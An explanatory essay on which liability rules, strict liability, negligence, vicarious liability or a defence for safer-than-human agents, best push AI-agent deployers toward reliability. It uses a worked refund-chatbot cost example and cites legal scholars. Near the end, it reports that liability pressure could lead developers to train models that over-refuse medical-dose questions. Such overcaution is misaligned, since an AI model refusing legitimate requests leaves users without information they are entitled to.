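# Which liability rules give AI deployers the strongest incentive to make agents reliable

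## How liability changes what a deployer spends on reliability

An AI agent is software, such as a customer-service chatbot, that answers questions or takes actions for a company or person with little step-by-step direction. When an agent's mistake costs someone money, liability law determines who must pay for the loss. A company has much more reason to prevent its agent's mistakes if it expects to pay for them than if it expects somebody else to.

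An online shop that puts an agent on its website to answer questions about refunds is a deployer, meaning a business that uses an agent to deal with customers or the public (some writers say "operator"). The company that built the underlying model or system is the developer. If the agent tells a customer that she can return a lamp from the clearance sale, she may buy it because of that answer and then find that the shop's policy doesn't allow the return. The agent can also harm third parties, who are people who never dealt with the shop, for example by giving out a stranger's home address as the place to send returns.

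The shop can test the agent before release and again before each change goes live, monitor it in use with automatic checks and records, and pay people to review, approve or correct individual answers, which is human oversight. These are all precautions, which cost money and lower the harm that the shop should expect its agent to cause.

Reliability is how consistently an agent does the right thing across repeated and varied cases, which is a stricter standard than getting a question right once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers calculated that these five would get all four variants right on four tries each, sixteen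 correct answers in a row, an average of 85.8% of the time.

This error rate doesn't reflect everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and the models worked without tools and in a single turn. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers also came from misreading images, and a refund agent seldom has to read them. Two findings still apply to deployers. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got wrong only on some runs. And when one of the stronger models failed within a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one. A shop that tests each question once, in one wording, will therefore miss a good share of the errors its agent later makes.

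For liability, the useful measure of an agent's reliability is the expected harm from its errors. An agent that misstates drug doses is less reliable in this sense than one that misstates opening hours equally often.

### Precaution cost plus expected harm

The economic theory of accidents treats precaution as something worth buying up to a point. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner made the early, mostly informal contributions around 1970, and economists then put the theory into equations. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard version. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm if one happens. Spending more lowers the probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less. The social aim is to make the sum

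*x + p(x)h*

as small as possible. At the minimum, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm: −*p′(x)h* = 1. Some accidents still happen at that point, because preventing them would cost more than they do.

The theory's clarity depends on some large assumptions. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) assumes that everyone is risk neutral, that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that a liable party pays damages equal to the harm done. He also leaves aside how wealth should be distributed, and counts only the benefits of an activity minus accident losses and the cost of preventing them. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice, and damages often differ from the harm done.

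Suppose that the refund agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a year and makes a wrong promise in 1% of them. If each wrong promise costs the customer $100, the harm comes to $1,000,000 a year. The $100 includes only real losses, such as money and time spent on something she cannot use, and excludes money that merely moves from the customer to the shop.

- Testing costs $150,000 a year and halves the errors.
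- Monitoring costs $100,000 and removes 40% of the errors that are left.
- Human review costs $250,000 and removes half of the errors that are left.

Each precaution reduces the harm that remains after the others, so their effects multiply. Together they leave 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% of the original harm.

| Precautions | Cost of precaution | Wrong promises a year | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
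| None | $0 | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Testing | $150,000 | 5,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Monitoring | $100,000 | 6,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Human review | $250,000 | 5,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $250,000 | 3,000 | $300,000 | **$550,000** |
| Testing and human review | $400,000 | 2,500 | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| Monitoring and human review | $350,000 | 3,000 | $300,000 | $650,000 |
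| All of them | $500,000 | 1,500 | $150,000 | $650,000 |

Testing plus monitoring has the lowest total cost, $550,000, of which $250,000 is precaution and $300,000 is harm. Adding human review raises the total to $650,000.

Four quite different mixes tie at $650,000, which makes them equally good on the economic measure, but harm ranges from $150,000 to $500,000. Customers would not consider them equal unless someone compensated them for the harm, which is one reason people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the law.

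### The Hand formula

American lawyers know this comparison as the Hand formula, after the judge Learned Hand. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal about a barge that broke away from a pier in New York harbour. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. In symbols, a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

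*B < PL*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss and *L* its size. The precaution in dispute was keeping an attendant aboard, a fairly close relative of human oversight.

Economists apply the formula to each additional precaution, so *B* is the cost of the next step and *PL* is the expected harm which that step alone would remove. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) puts the right level of care at the point where the marginal cost of a precaution equals the marginal reduction in expected harm. Testing precautions only as a package can hide a step that is not worth taking. The refund agent's precautions include such a step, yet the package passes because it costs $500,000 and prevents $850,000 of harm.

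For the refund agent, testing costs $150,000 and prevents $500,000 in losses. Adding monitoring costs another $100,000 and prevents another $200,000. Adding human review to both costs another $250,000 but prevents only another $150,000, so it fails a cost-benefit test.

The order in which a shop considers precautions matters. If it had no others in place, human review would easily be worth adding, since it would cost $250,000 and prevent $500,000 in harm. But suppose a shop already has monitoring and human review and does no testing. Its total cost is $650,000, and no single change would lower it. Adding testing would cost $150,000 and prevent exactly $150,000 in harm, while dropping either existing precaution would raise the total. The shop can reach the best mix only by replacing human review with testing, and it would never find that swap by checking precautions one at a time. A court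 or company therefore has to compare whole mixes, as in the table.

### Care, activity level and who can prevent the harm

How carefully a company runs its agent is separate from how much it uses the agent and for which tasks. Shavell's 1980 paper was the first to build this distinction between care and activity level into the formal theory of liability. He illustrates it with driving. A driver takes care by keeping to the speed limit and watching the road. His activity level is the number of miles he drives, and every extra mile adds some risk to pedestrians however well he drives.

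The social aim then has a second part. If *z* is the number of times the injurer engages in the activity and *b(z)* the benefit from it, society wants to maximise

*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*,

where *x* and *p(x)h* are now the care cost and the expected harm each time. The best level of activity is the one at which the benefit of one more instance just equals the care it needs plus the harm it can still be expected to cause.

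The refund agent's costs all scale with the number of conversations. With testing and monitoring in place, each conversation costs 25 cents in precautions and causes 30 cents of expected harm, so it is worth having only if it brings more than 55 cents of benefit. A deployer that pays only the 25 cents will use its agent too much.

Benefit here means the agent's advantage over the next best way of answering a customer's question, which for most shops is a clerk who is slower, costs more and also makes mistakes. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that an agent that performs worse than people may still be worth using because it saves money. The shop can also reduce its use of the agent selectively. For example, it might keep the agent for parcel tracking and send questions about clearance items to a person.

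Whether that last decision counts as activity or as care depends on the courts, which have had little occasion to settle the question for AI agents. Shavell remarks that, for his argument, the only thing that matters about activity level is that courts leave it out when they decide how careful someone should have been. They leave it out because they would struggle to say, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. If a court held that a careful shop would never let an agent discuss clearance items, the choice of topics would become a matter of care.

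Assuming that costs scale with volume simplifies the analysis. Monitoring and human review costs probably grow roughly in line with the number of conversations, but much of the testing costs the same whether the agent talks to a thousand people or a million. Shavell notes that the basic conclusions about activity level hold without strict proportionality. Fixed costs would matter for small deployers, however. If testing cost a flat $150,000, a shop with 100,000 conversations a year would spend that sum to prevent $50,000 of harm.

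So far, only the shop has been able to prevent the errors. Economists call such accidents unilateral. Shavell's examples include a water main that floods somebody's basement and a surgeon who performs the wrong operation on an anaesthetised patient. The stranger whose address the agent gives out can't prevent the harm either. In a bilateral accident, the victim can also take care, so the sum to minimise becomes *x + y + p(x, y)h*, where *y* is what the victim spends on care.

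A wrong promise about a refund is bilateral, since the customer could read the returns policy herself. Once the shop tests and monitors, a wrong promise turns up in 0.3% of conversations, so with $100 at stake her expected loss is 30 cents. If she values her time at $20 an hour and always understands what she reads, checking the policy is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 54 seconds. With $2,000 at stake, her expected loss would be $6, so it would be worth spending 15 minutes, or $5 of her time, reading the policy.

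With AI agents, the developer's choices matter as well as the deployer's. Herbosch therefore describes harm from agents as often bilateral or even multilateral, and asks how each liability rule affects the developer, the deployer and the victim. He also notes that some victims, such as a patient who does not know that software analyzed her scan, cannot protect themselves.

### The liability rules

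Without liability, whoever is harmed bears the loss. The shop might still spend money on reliability to keep customers from going elsewhere, but only if they can tell one shop's risk from another's. Shavell gives the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know the average risk but cannot observe any particular kitchen, a restaurant that pays for better hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to pay. Customers using a shop's chat agent know even less about how thoroughly the shop tested it. If reputation has no effect, the shop saves its $250,000 and its customers lose $1,000,000.

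Liability changes a deployer's financial calculation by making it bear some of the loss its agent causes others. Herbosch (2025) writes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a company may skip a safety investment if it expects liability claims to cost less than the precaution, though he acknowledges that ethics and reputation also matter. The liability rule determines how much of the loss the deployer bears and under what conditions.

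Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution the court requires. Residual harm is the harm that remains after a company has taken due care. If a court set due care for the refund agent at testing plus monitoring, residual harm would be $300,000 a year. The shop would bear that loss under strict liability, and the customers would bear it under negligence.

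Negligence is the usual rule in the United States. According to Shavell (2018), courts there impose strict liability only for activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. He thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake. A refund chatbot would meet neither condition.

Courts can adjust either rule to account for the victim's conduct. If contributory negligence is a defence, a careless victim recovers nothing. Under comparative negligence, a careless injurer and a careless victim share the loss. Negligent misrepresentation is a special form of negligence in which one person carelessly gives false information and another suffers a loss by reasonably relying on it.

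Other rules depend on the relationship between the parties or on the kind of thing that caused the damage. Vicarious liability makes an employer strictly liable for an employee's wrong, meaning that the employer must pay even if it was not at fault. The employee must still have done something wrong. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this rule to companies that delegate work to AI agents, assuming the company has enough control over the agent. They add that the company could face claims for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. Herbosch thinks the comparison with employees is misplaced and that present-day agents are more like ordinary products.

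Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, so it applies mainly to the developer. In American law, this liability is strict for manufacturing defects. For design defects, courts generally ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to a negligence test. Herbosch says most harmful AI outputs fall into the design category, so product liability for AI is less strict than its reputation suggests.

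Calabresi proposed that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions at least expense. That party could be the deployer, the developer or the customer.

### What "strongest" can mean

The strongest incentive may mean the one that leads deployers to take the most precautions. By that standard, a rule that led the shop to adopt every precaution in the table would be better than one that led it to adopt only testing and monitoring, because it would cut the number of wrong promises from 3,000 to 1,500.

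Economists usually look instead for the rule that comes closest to making the deployer buy every precaution worth its cost, and no others. By this standard, the push into human review is a defect. The shop would spend $250,000 to prevent 1,500 errors, or about $167 to prevent each $100 loss. Compensating all of those customers in full would cost $150,000, which is $100,000 less.

Taken literally, "the most precaution" sets no limit on what a deployer should do. Herbosch notes that a deployer could in theory avoid damage by checking every output by hand, but that this would make the agent much less useful. Gabison and Xian say that human oversight is the gold standard in AI governance principles but is costly in many real applications. A heavy enough penalty would make the deployer stop using the agent, which would eliminate its errors along with all the conversations that were worth more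 than 55 cents.

The table may undercount the harm, which could justify more precaution than it indicates. Its $100 figure leaves out the time a customer spends arguing with the shop and any harm to third parties. The best mix of precautions depends on this figure. Testing plus monitoring is cheapest when a wrong promise does between $50 and about $167 of harm. Above $167, human review pays for itself, and both meanings of "strongest" lead to the same recommendation. The recommendations would probably seldom differ for an agent that advises on drug doses, because each error does so much harm. They do differ for a refund agent, and part of the disagreement over liability rules is about how much an error costs.

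Companies can also undercount the benefits of AI agents. Herbosch argues that some benefits go to people who are neither developer nor deployer, for instance when experience with an imperfect system makes later versions safer. If companies bear all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, they may hold back agents that would have been worth having. He suggests that society could carry some of the loss through insurance schemes or subsidies. This argument is stronger for medical tools and driverless cars than for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, because the shop and its customers get nearly all of the chatbot's benefit.

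## The case for strict liability

A shop that is liable for all the harm its refund agent causes pays for its precautions and for whatever harm they fail to prevent, which are the two costs society wants to keep low. Of the eight possible mixes of testing, monitoring and human review, the shop will choose testing plus monitoring, because it costs the shop $550,000 a year, less than any other mix. In his 1980 paper, Shavell proves the general result that under strict liability, the best choice for the injurer is also the best choice for society.

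### Leaving the choice of precautions to the deployer

Under strict liability, a court has to establish only that the agent caused the customer's loss and how large the loss was. Under negligence, it also has to know how much monitoring, testing and human review cost and how many errors each catches, because otherwise it cannot say which combination a careful deployer would have used.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that strict liability is easier to apply because courts avoid hard questions about what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he adds that the government doesn't have to know which steps make a system safe, because liability leaves companies to find out. He is talking about AI laboratories,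 which employ most of the experts. An online shop knows far less about AI than a laboratory does, but it knows its own returns policy, customers and chat records better than a judge would.

Strict liability also gives deployers a reason to adopt and develop better precautions before courts require them. Suppose that better software cut the cost of human review from $250,000 to $100,000 a year. Adding review to testing and monitoring would still prevent $150,000 of harm, so a strictly liable shop would add it and save $50,000. Under negligence, a shop that already met the court's standard would have no reason to add review until a court raised the standard. Shavell similarly argues that if due care doesn't cover how much a firm spends on inventing safer methods, a firm that endangers strangers will spend too little on it. Weil expects negligence to require only well-established safety practices,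 and concludes that only strict liability rewards companies for looking beyond them.

Under strict liability, the refund shop has an incentive to keep monitoring, because dropping it would save $100,000 on precautions but add $200,000 in damages. TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, argued in a letter to Rhode Island legislators about a bill on AI developers that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". But the shop's incentive would disappear only if its payments stayed the same however much harm the agent did. The incentive does weaken when customers don't claim or the shop can't pay.

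### Using the agent less

Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its agent. Suppose the shop could move some conversations from its clerks to the agent and save 40 cents on each, before counting precautions and the agent's errors. Testing and monitoring cost 25 cents per conversation, and the agent still causes 30 cents of expected harm, so society spends 55 cents to save 40.

Under negligence, a careful shop pays only the 25 cents. It gains 15 cents on every conversation it moves to the agent, while society loses 15 cents. Over a million conversations, the shop would be $150,000 better off and its customers $300,000 worse off. More precaution would not help, because the total is already at its minimum of 55 cents. The only improvement is to leave these conversations with the clerks, but a shop that has taken due care has no reason to do so. A strictly liable shop would keep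 the clerks, because it would have to pay the full 55 cents and would lose 15 cents on each conversation it moved.

Shavell uses taxis as his business example. If careful taxi drivers don't have to compensate the pedestrians they injure, fares cover the cost of driving but not the cost of accidents. Fares are then too low, people take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, drivers raise fares by the expected accident loss and demand falls.

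This result depends partly on pedestrians having no dealings with the taxi company. Shavell finds that negligence can produce the right amount of activity when the victims are customers who know the average risk, since they treat it as part of the price. If shoppers knew that each conversation with the agent cost them 30 cents on average, the shop would have to lower its prices to keep them, and so would bear the loss itself. The 40-cent example therefore works only if the agent harms strangers or its customers underestimate the risk. A stranger whose address the agent gives out can't influence the shop's prices. If the whole harm fell on customers, the shop would profit from the switch only if they put the expected loss below 15 cents, half its real size. Many probably would, because shoppers have little way of knowing how often an agent is wrong.

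Strict liability avoids this dependence on what customers know, because the shop compensates them whether or not they foresaw the risk. Shavell limits this claim to losses that money can compensate. A patient who underestimates the chance that an agent's drug advice will kill her would still use the agent too much, however much her family could later recover in damages.

Under negligence, a court could also discourage excessive use by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile. Shavell shows that when injurers put strangers at risk, the best due-care standard is generally higher than it would be if courts could control activity directly. If the court required all three precautions, each conversation would cost the shop 50 cents, and the shop would no longer move conversations to the agent that save only 40 cents.

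But this remedy has side effects. In a conversation where the agent saves 60 cents, using it with testing and monitoring leaves society 5 cents better off. Adding human review raises the total cost to 65 cents and leaves society 5 cents worse off, yet the shop keeps using the agent because it pays only 50 cents.

Shavell's theory does not require strict liability for every chatbot. In his 1980 paper, he suggests that courts already apply the rule to wild animals and ultrahazardous activities because the injurer is doing something distinctive that creates a real risk, while the victims are going about ordinary life. A customer asking a shop about a refund is also going about ordinary life. But in his 2018 paper, Shavell argues against requiring an activity to be uncommon and still sees merit in requiring it to be dangerous. An agent that advises on drug doses might meet that requirement, unlike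 one that handles refunds.

### Replacing clerks with agents

Under vicarious liability, a shop pays when its refund clerk carelessly misstates the returns policy. If the shop would not be liable for the same mistake by an AI agent, it could reduce its legal costs by replacing the clerk with one.

For example, suppose a clerk costs a shop 60 cents per conversation in wages and causes 10 cents of expected harm, all through carelessness, so the shop pays for it. An agent costs 30 cents per conversation to run, which is 40 cents less than the clerk's total of 70 cents.

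| Cost per conversation | Clerk | Agent under negligence | Agent under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages or running costs | 60¢ | 30¢ | 30¢ |
| Precautions | 0¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Harm the shop pays for | 10¢ | 0¢ | 30¢ |
| **Total for the shop** | **70¢** | **55¢** | **85¢** |
| Harm left with customers | 0¢ | 30¢ | 0¢ |
| **Total for society** | **70¢** | **85¢** | **85¢** |

If negligence governs the agent, the switch triples the harm and reduces the shop's bill for harm to zero.

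Several legal scholars want to close this gap by treating AI agents somewhat like staff. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) says that some corporations have already noticed the gap and are rapidly automating work to limit their liability. He would count an algorithm as an employee, for liability purposes, if the corporation substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. A shop's refund agent would probably qualify, since the shop decides what the agent may discuss and saves wages by using it. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) was more cautious about the details and found that most available models of vicarious liability failed his criteria.

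Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for strict liability outright. An AI agent has no money to pay damages and its victims can do little to protect themselves, so she would hold the person or company it works for liable. That party can train the agent better, buy insurance and use the agent less, and Lior relies on Shavell for the last point. Employers ordinarily escape liability for things employees do outside their jobs. Lior thinks this exception would never apply to AI, because an AI agent has no purposes of its own. That is harder to maintain for agents that plan their own steps, and a deployer might well argue that an agent's strange behaviour was unrelated to its task.

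Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, sees a related danger in borrowing from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under agency law, a person's liability for someone else's wrongs depends partly on how much control they have over that person. Applying this principle naively to AI would reward a company for failing to control its agent. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

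The comparison with employees isn't enough to justify strict liability. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, agree that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. They would therefore keep whatever standard already governs the work, which may be negligence, strict liability or the especially high duty of a fiduciary, such as a trustee. When a language model accuses a real person of a crime it made up, they prefer negligence, which depends on whether the people who designed and trained the model took reasonable care.

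If courts applied vicarious liability to AI, the result would fall between negligence and strict liability, because vicarious liability still requires a wrong by the employee. The deployer would pay whenever the agent gave an answer that would have been careless coming from a clerk, however well the deployer had tested the agent. This is stricter than holding the deployer liable only when its own staff were careless. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) pointed out that a learning algorithm can cause harm even when every human involved is innocent.

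A Rhode Island bill would enact a version of this rule. Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would be negligent, or an intentional tort or crime, if an adult human did it. It would apply to developers rather than deployers, and only if neither the user nor a company that modified the system was at fault. The developer would not be liable if it showed that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. In March 2026 a committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

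TechNet objected that a human standard is too vague for general-purpose models, which do many jobs. That is a fair complaint for developers, but a deployer has usually given its agent one job, and for refunds the comparison with a human is easy. If a clerk has the policy on her screen and promises a refund it forbids, she has almost certainly been careless, so the middle rule would hold the shop liable for nearly everything that strict liability would. The two rules differ more in jobs where careful people often make mistakes, such as reading medical scans.

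### Whether negligence reaches the decision to deploy

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts applying negligence rarely ask whether a careful business would have given the job to an agent at all, though in principle they could. In Weil's example, if he runs somebody over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking for standard precautions and ignoring the decision to train and deploy the system.

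Weil writes mainly about developers of the most advanced AI and about catastrophes up to human extinction. Many of his proposals, including punitive damages for near misses, have little to do with a refund agent. He also stresses that nobody knows how to make very advanced systems safe, so established practices may not be enough. That argument is weaker against deployers of ordinary agents, because testing, monitoring and human review are familiar precautions, and a customer's lawyer can point to the one the shop left out.

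His observation about the SUV does apply to deployers. A shop decides whether to replace a clerk with an agent, whether to let the agent discuss clearance items, and whether to run it overnight when nobody can step in. According to Weil, a plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that some well-established precaution would have prevented the injury. Declining to use an agent is unlikely to count as such a precaution.

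Courts may be less narrow than he predicts. American agency law, as Kolt describes it, already makes people liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Ayres and Balkin want regulation to cover companies' "choices to use AI in the first place". A judge could use these ideas to hold that an obviously unsuitable agent should never have dealt with the public, but would find it much harder to rule on the 40-cent conversations, where the agent is reasonably good and the shop uses it only somewhat too much.

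Weil's remedy would also not cover most deployers. He wants strict liability for AI because he considers the development of frontier systems abnormally dangerous. Asked in his AXRP interview about a model that one company builds, another fine-tunes and a third deploys, he said a court would have to examine each step and apply negligence to any that wasn't abnormally dangerous. Deploying a refund chatbot would almost certainly fall under negligence. The case for holding ordinary deployers strictly liable therefore has to rest on Shavell's argument about activity or on the comparison with employees.

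Strict liability can also be limited to certain tasks. For AI that does financial and legal work, Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes keeping existing duties of care and loyalty and adding strict liability for failures of execution. If an agent gave poor investment advice, the existing duties would apply, but if it bought the wrong shares, strict liability would.

### Agents that are safer than people or benefit others

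Strict liability can discourage a company from adopting an agent that would reduce harm. Suppose that employees doing a job cause 20 cents of harm per case, only 2 cents of it through carelessness, and that an agent would cause 5 cents. If the company is liable only for carelessness by its employees but strictly liable for the agent, it pays 2 cents per case with employees and would pay 5 cents with the agent. If their other costs are equal, it will keep the employees, although the agent would prevent three-quarters of the harm.

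Ryan Abbott's article *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes that a supplier that can show its machine is safer than a reasonable person should face negligence instead of strict liability. The court would judge what the machine did rather than how the supplier designed it. The defence in the Rhode Island bill similarly excuses a system that met the human standard. Either approach removes most of the penalty on safer agents, but it also gives up some of strict liability's control over activity levels, because victims again bear part of the loss.

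The problem is more serious where more human error already goes uncompensated. Employers pay for few of the mistakes that careful doctors make, so strict liability could discourage them from deploying a good diagnostic agent. Refund clerks' mistakes are mostly careless, so their employers are already liable for them, and a safer agent would reduce what those employers pay.

Herbosch also worries about benefits that the deployer can't collect. Weil accepts that AI can have such benefits but would pay for them directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. He calls relief from liability a poorly targeted subsidy because it is worth most to the companies whose agents do the most harm, and they may not be the ones whose work helps others. He says relief could make sense in one case, where liability would prevent more benefit to others than harm and governments had no more precise way to reward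 that benefit. This exception may matter for hospitals trying out new agents, unless they can get grants to do so.

### Customers' own care

A customer who knows the shop will cover any loss has less reason to read the returns policy. Shavell agrees that this is a defect. When victims can take precautions, plain strict liability gives the wrong result no matter how well customers understand the risk.

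He solves this by adding a defence of contributory negligence, so that a careless customer recovers nothing. In his model of services and other things that people use up when they buy them, the combined rule works whether customers know each seller's risk, know only the average, or misjudge even that. If they misjudge the average, it is the only one of the rules he considers that works. Sellers take the right precautions and their prices reflect the remaining harm, while customers take care to protect their claims.

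The defence doesn't ensure that people choose the right level of activity. In Shavell's example, the price of a power mower can include the expected harm from owning it, but a compensated owner has no reason to mow less often. A customer who pays a flat monthly fee for unlimited use of an AI assistant is in much the same position. Where victims are strangers who can also change how much they expose themselves to the risk, Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm alone gets both sides' activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the entire loss, which is impossible.

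The defence also requires courts to decide how careful a customer should be. With $100 at stake, checking the shop's policy isn't worth even a minute of her time. If courts expected every customer to check, most claims would fail and the shop would lose most of its incentive to make its agent reliable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal declined to require a passenger to check a chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website.

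For a refund agent, leaving out the defence might do little harm. Checking usually isn't worth the time for a customer with $100 at stake. With $2,000 at stake, skipping a 15-minute check saves $5 of her time but leaves a $6 expected loss, so it wastes only $1. She also has some reason to be careful whatever the rule, because damages seldom cover the time and annoyance of arguing with a shop. The defence is more valuable when the stakes are high and checking is easy, as when a business is about to place a large order based on an agent's answer.

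### Small deployers

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so a company with a tenth as many conversations as another owes roughly a tenth as much in damages. It also lets small companies choose different precautions from large ones. Suppose testing costs a flat $150,000, while monitoring costs 10 cents a conversation and human review 25 cents. A company with 100,000 conversations a year would skip testing and spend $35,000 on monitoring and review. It would pay another $30,000 in damages, for a total of $65,000. If a court applying negligence required the testing that suits a larger company, the small one would do better to ignore the standard and pay for the harm, so it would in effect already be strictly liable.

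If the court instead set the right standard for a shop of that size, the shop would avoid the $30,000 in damages under negligence. Those damages are the real extra burden of strict liability, and they come to 30 cents a conversation, the same as the large shop pays. Waiving them for small firms would encourage those firms to use agents in conversations that cost more than they are worth.

Unpredictable losses are a better reason for concern. Shavell assumes that firms care only about average losses, but a single serious case could put a small shop out of business, for example if its agent disclosed someone's address and an assault followed. The shop might also have to pay for someone else's mistake. Weil explains that in most American states a victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the companies responsible, which must then try to recover the others' shares. A shop with two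 employees would probably struggle to recover an AI developer's share.

Insurance can turn these risks into a regular premium. Lior expects insurers to keep deployers careful through pricing, coverage caps and deductibles, as they do in other fields. TechNet thinks developers' exposure under the Rhode Island bill would be hard to predict or insure.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would duplicate insurance that potential victims already have. This could leave them worse off if they valued the added safety less than the increase in total insurance costs. His objection is strongest for bodily injuries, which health insurance often covers, and weaker for losses that hardly anyone is insured against, such as those from a chatbot's wrong promise about a lamp.

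## The case for negligence

If a court sets due care for the refund agent at testing plus monitoring, a shop that meets this standard pays $250,000 a year, and its customers bear the $300,000 of residual harm. A shop that does less pays for both its precautions and the harm, as it would under strict liability.

| Precautions | Shop pays under strict liability | Shop pays under negligence | Customers bear under negligence |
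|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Monitoring | $700,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| Testing | $650,000 | $650,000 | $0 |
| Testing and monitoring | **$550,000** | **$250,000** | $300,000 |
| All of them | $650,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |

Testing plus monitoring is the shop's cheapest choice under both strict liability and negligence. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, gives the conditions under which the two rules lead to the same choice. Courts must find a defendant negligent whenever it omits a precaution worth its cost, and damages must equal the harm. Even then, the rules give the same incentives only for conduct that courts examine, so under negligence a careful shop may still use its agent too much.

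If a shop stops monitoring, its costs rise by $400,000 under negligence but by only $100,000 under strict liability. The increase is larger under negligence because the shop becomes liable for all the harm, not only for the extra errors. If the managers wrongly believe that each error does $30 of harm instead of $100, they would drop monitoring under strict liability, expecting to pay $300,000 without it and $340,000 with it. Under negligence they would keep it, because meeting the standard costs $250,000, less than the $300,000 they would expect to pay without it. This advantage disappears if courts make a careless shop pay only for the errors that monitoring would have caught.

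### Why Herbosch and Ramakrishnan favour negligence

Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for most of the harm their agents cause, but he thinks strict liability is too inflexible for deployers. He would have courts ask whether the deployer reasonably relied on the agent for the task, and demand more care from deployers who knew more about its limits. A doctor who knows the error rate of a simple scan-reading tool would face something close to strict liability. The user of a self-driving car would face a lower standard, because the car can fail in too many ways for the user to understand them all.

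On this scale, the refund shop is closer to the doctor because it wrote the returns policy, can read the agent's conversations, and has given the agent one narrow job.

Herbosch describes a deployer's duties as beginning with the choice of an agent that suits the task and continuing for as long as the deployer relies on it. Supervision can mean reading every output, checking only the notable ones or reviewing the agent's general performance. He would relax the standard somewhat for people who oversee routine work, because nobody stays alert indefinitely and people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. A strictly liable deployer gets no such allowance, but it also has good reason to check whether its reviewers are still paying attention.

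If a deployer's duty of care grows with what it knows, deployers could have a reason to avoid learning about errors. A shop that never opens the developer's error reports should not owe its customers less care than a shop that reads them. Herbosch's approach therefore works only if courts also treat a deployer as knowing what it could easily have learned.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) defends negligence for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current agents run, because of its breadth. Negligence covers almost any kind of careless conduct, whereas product liability depends on somebody selling or distributing a product, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. This difference matters to deployers too, since a shop that builds its own agent to handle refunds doesn't sell that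 agent.

His other main argument concerns benefits to outsiders. Suppose a user asks a model how much of a common medicine is safe. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves would train the model to refuse such questions too often. A pharmacy that deploys an agent can similarly tell it to send every question about doses to a pharmacist.

Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block a risky answer. He argues that only a payment tied to that kind of answer would change the developer's decision, and he doubts that any legislature will create one soon. Like the earlier arguments about outside benefits, his reply is stronger for medical information than for refunds, because a shop loses sales if its agent refuses to answer customers.

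American courts will probably choose negligence in any case. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo says courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo still expects negligence to push companies towards better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. The refund shop would almost certainly be held to a negligence standard too.

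### What firms and customers gain

Under negligence, a careful shop saves $300,000 a year compared with strict liability. If it knows what due care is, it can also avoid rare, very large claims, such as one over an assault that follows its agent disclosing an address.

The saving comes from the 3,000 customers who still lose $100 each. Most people can absorb a $100 loss, and spreading the harm this thinly may be better than bankrupting a small business. The comparison is different for an agent that advises on drug doses, because one patient may suffer the whole loss.

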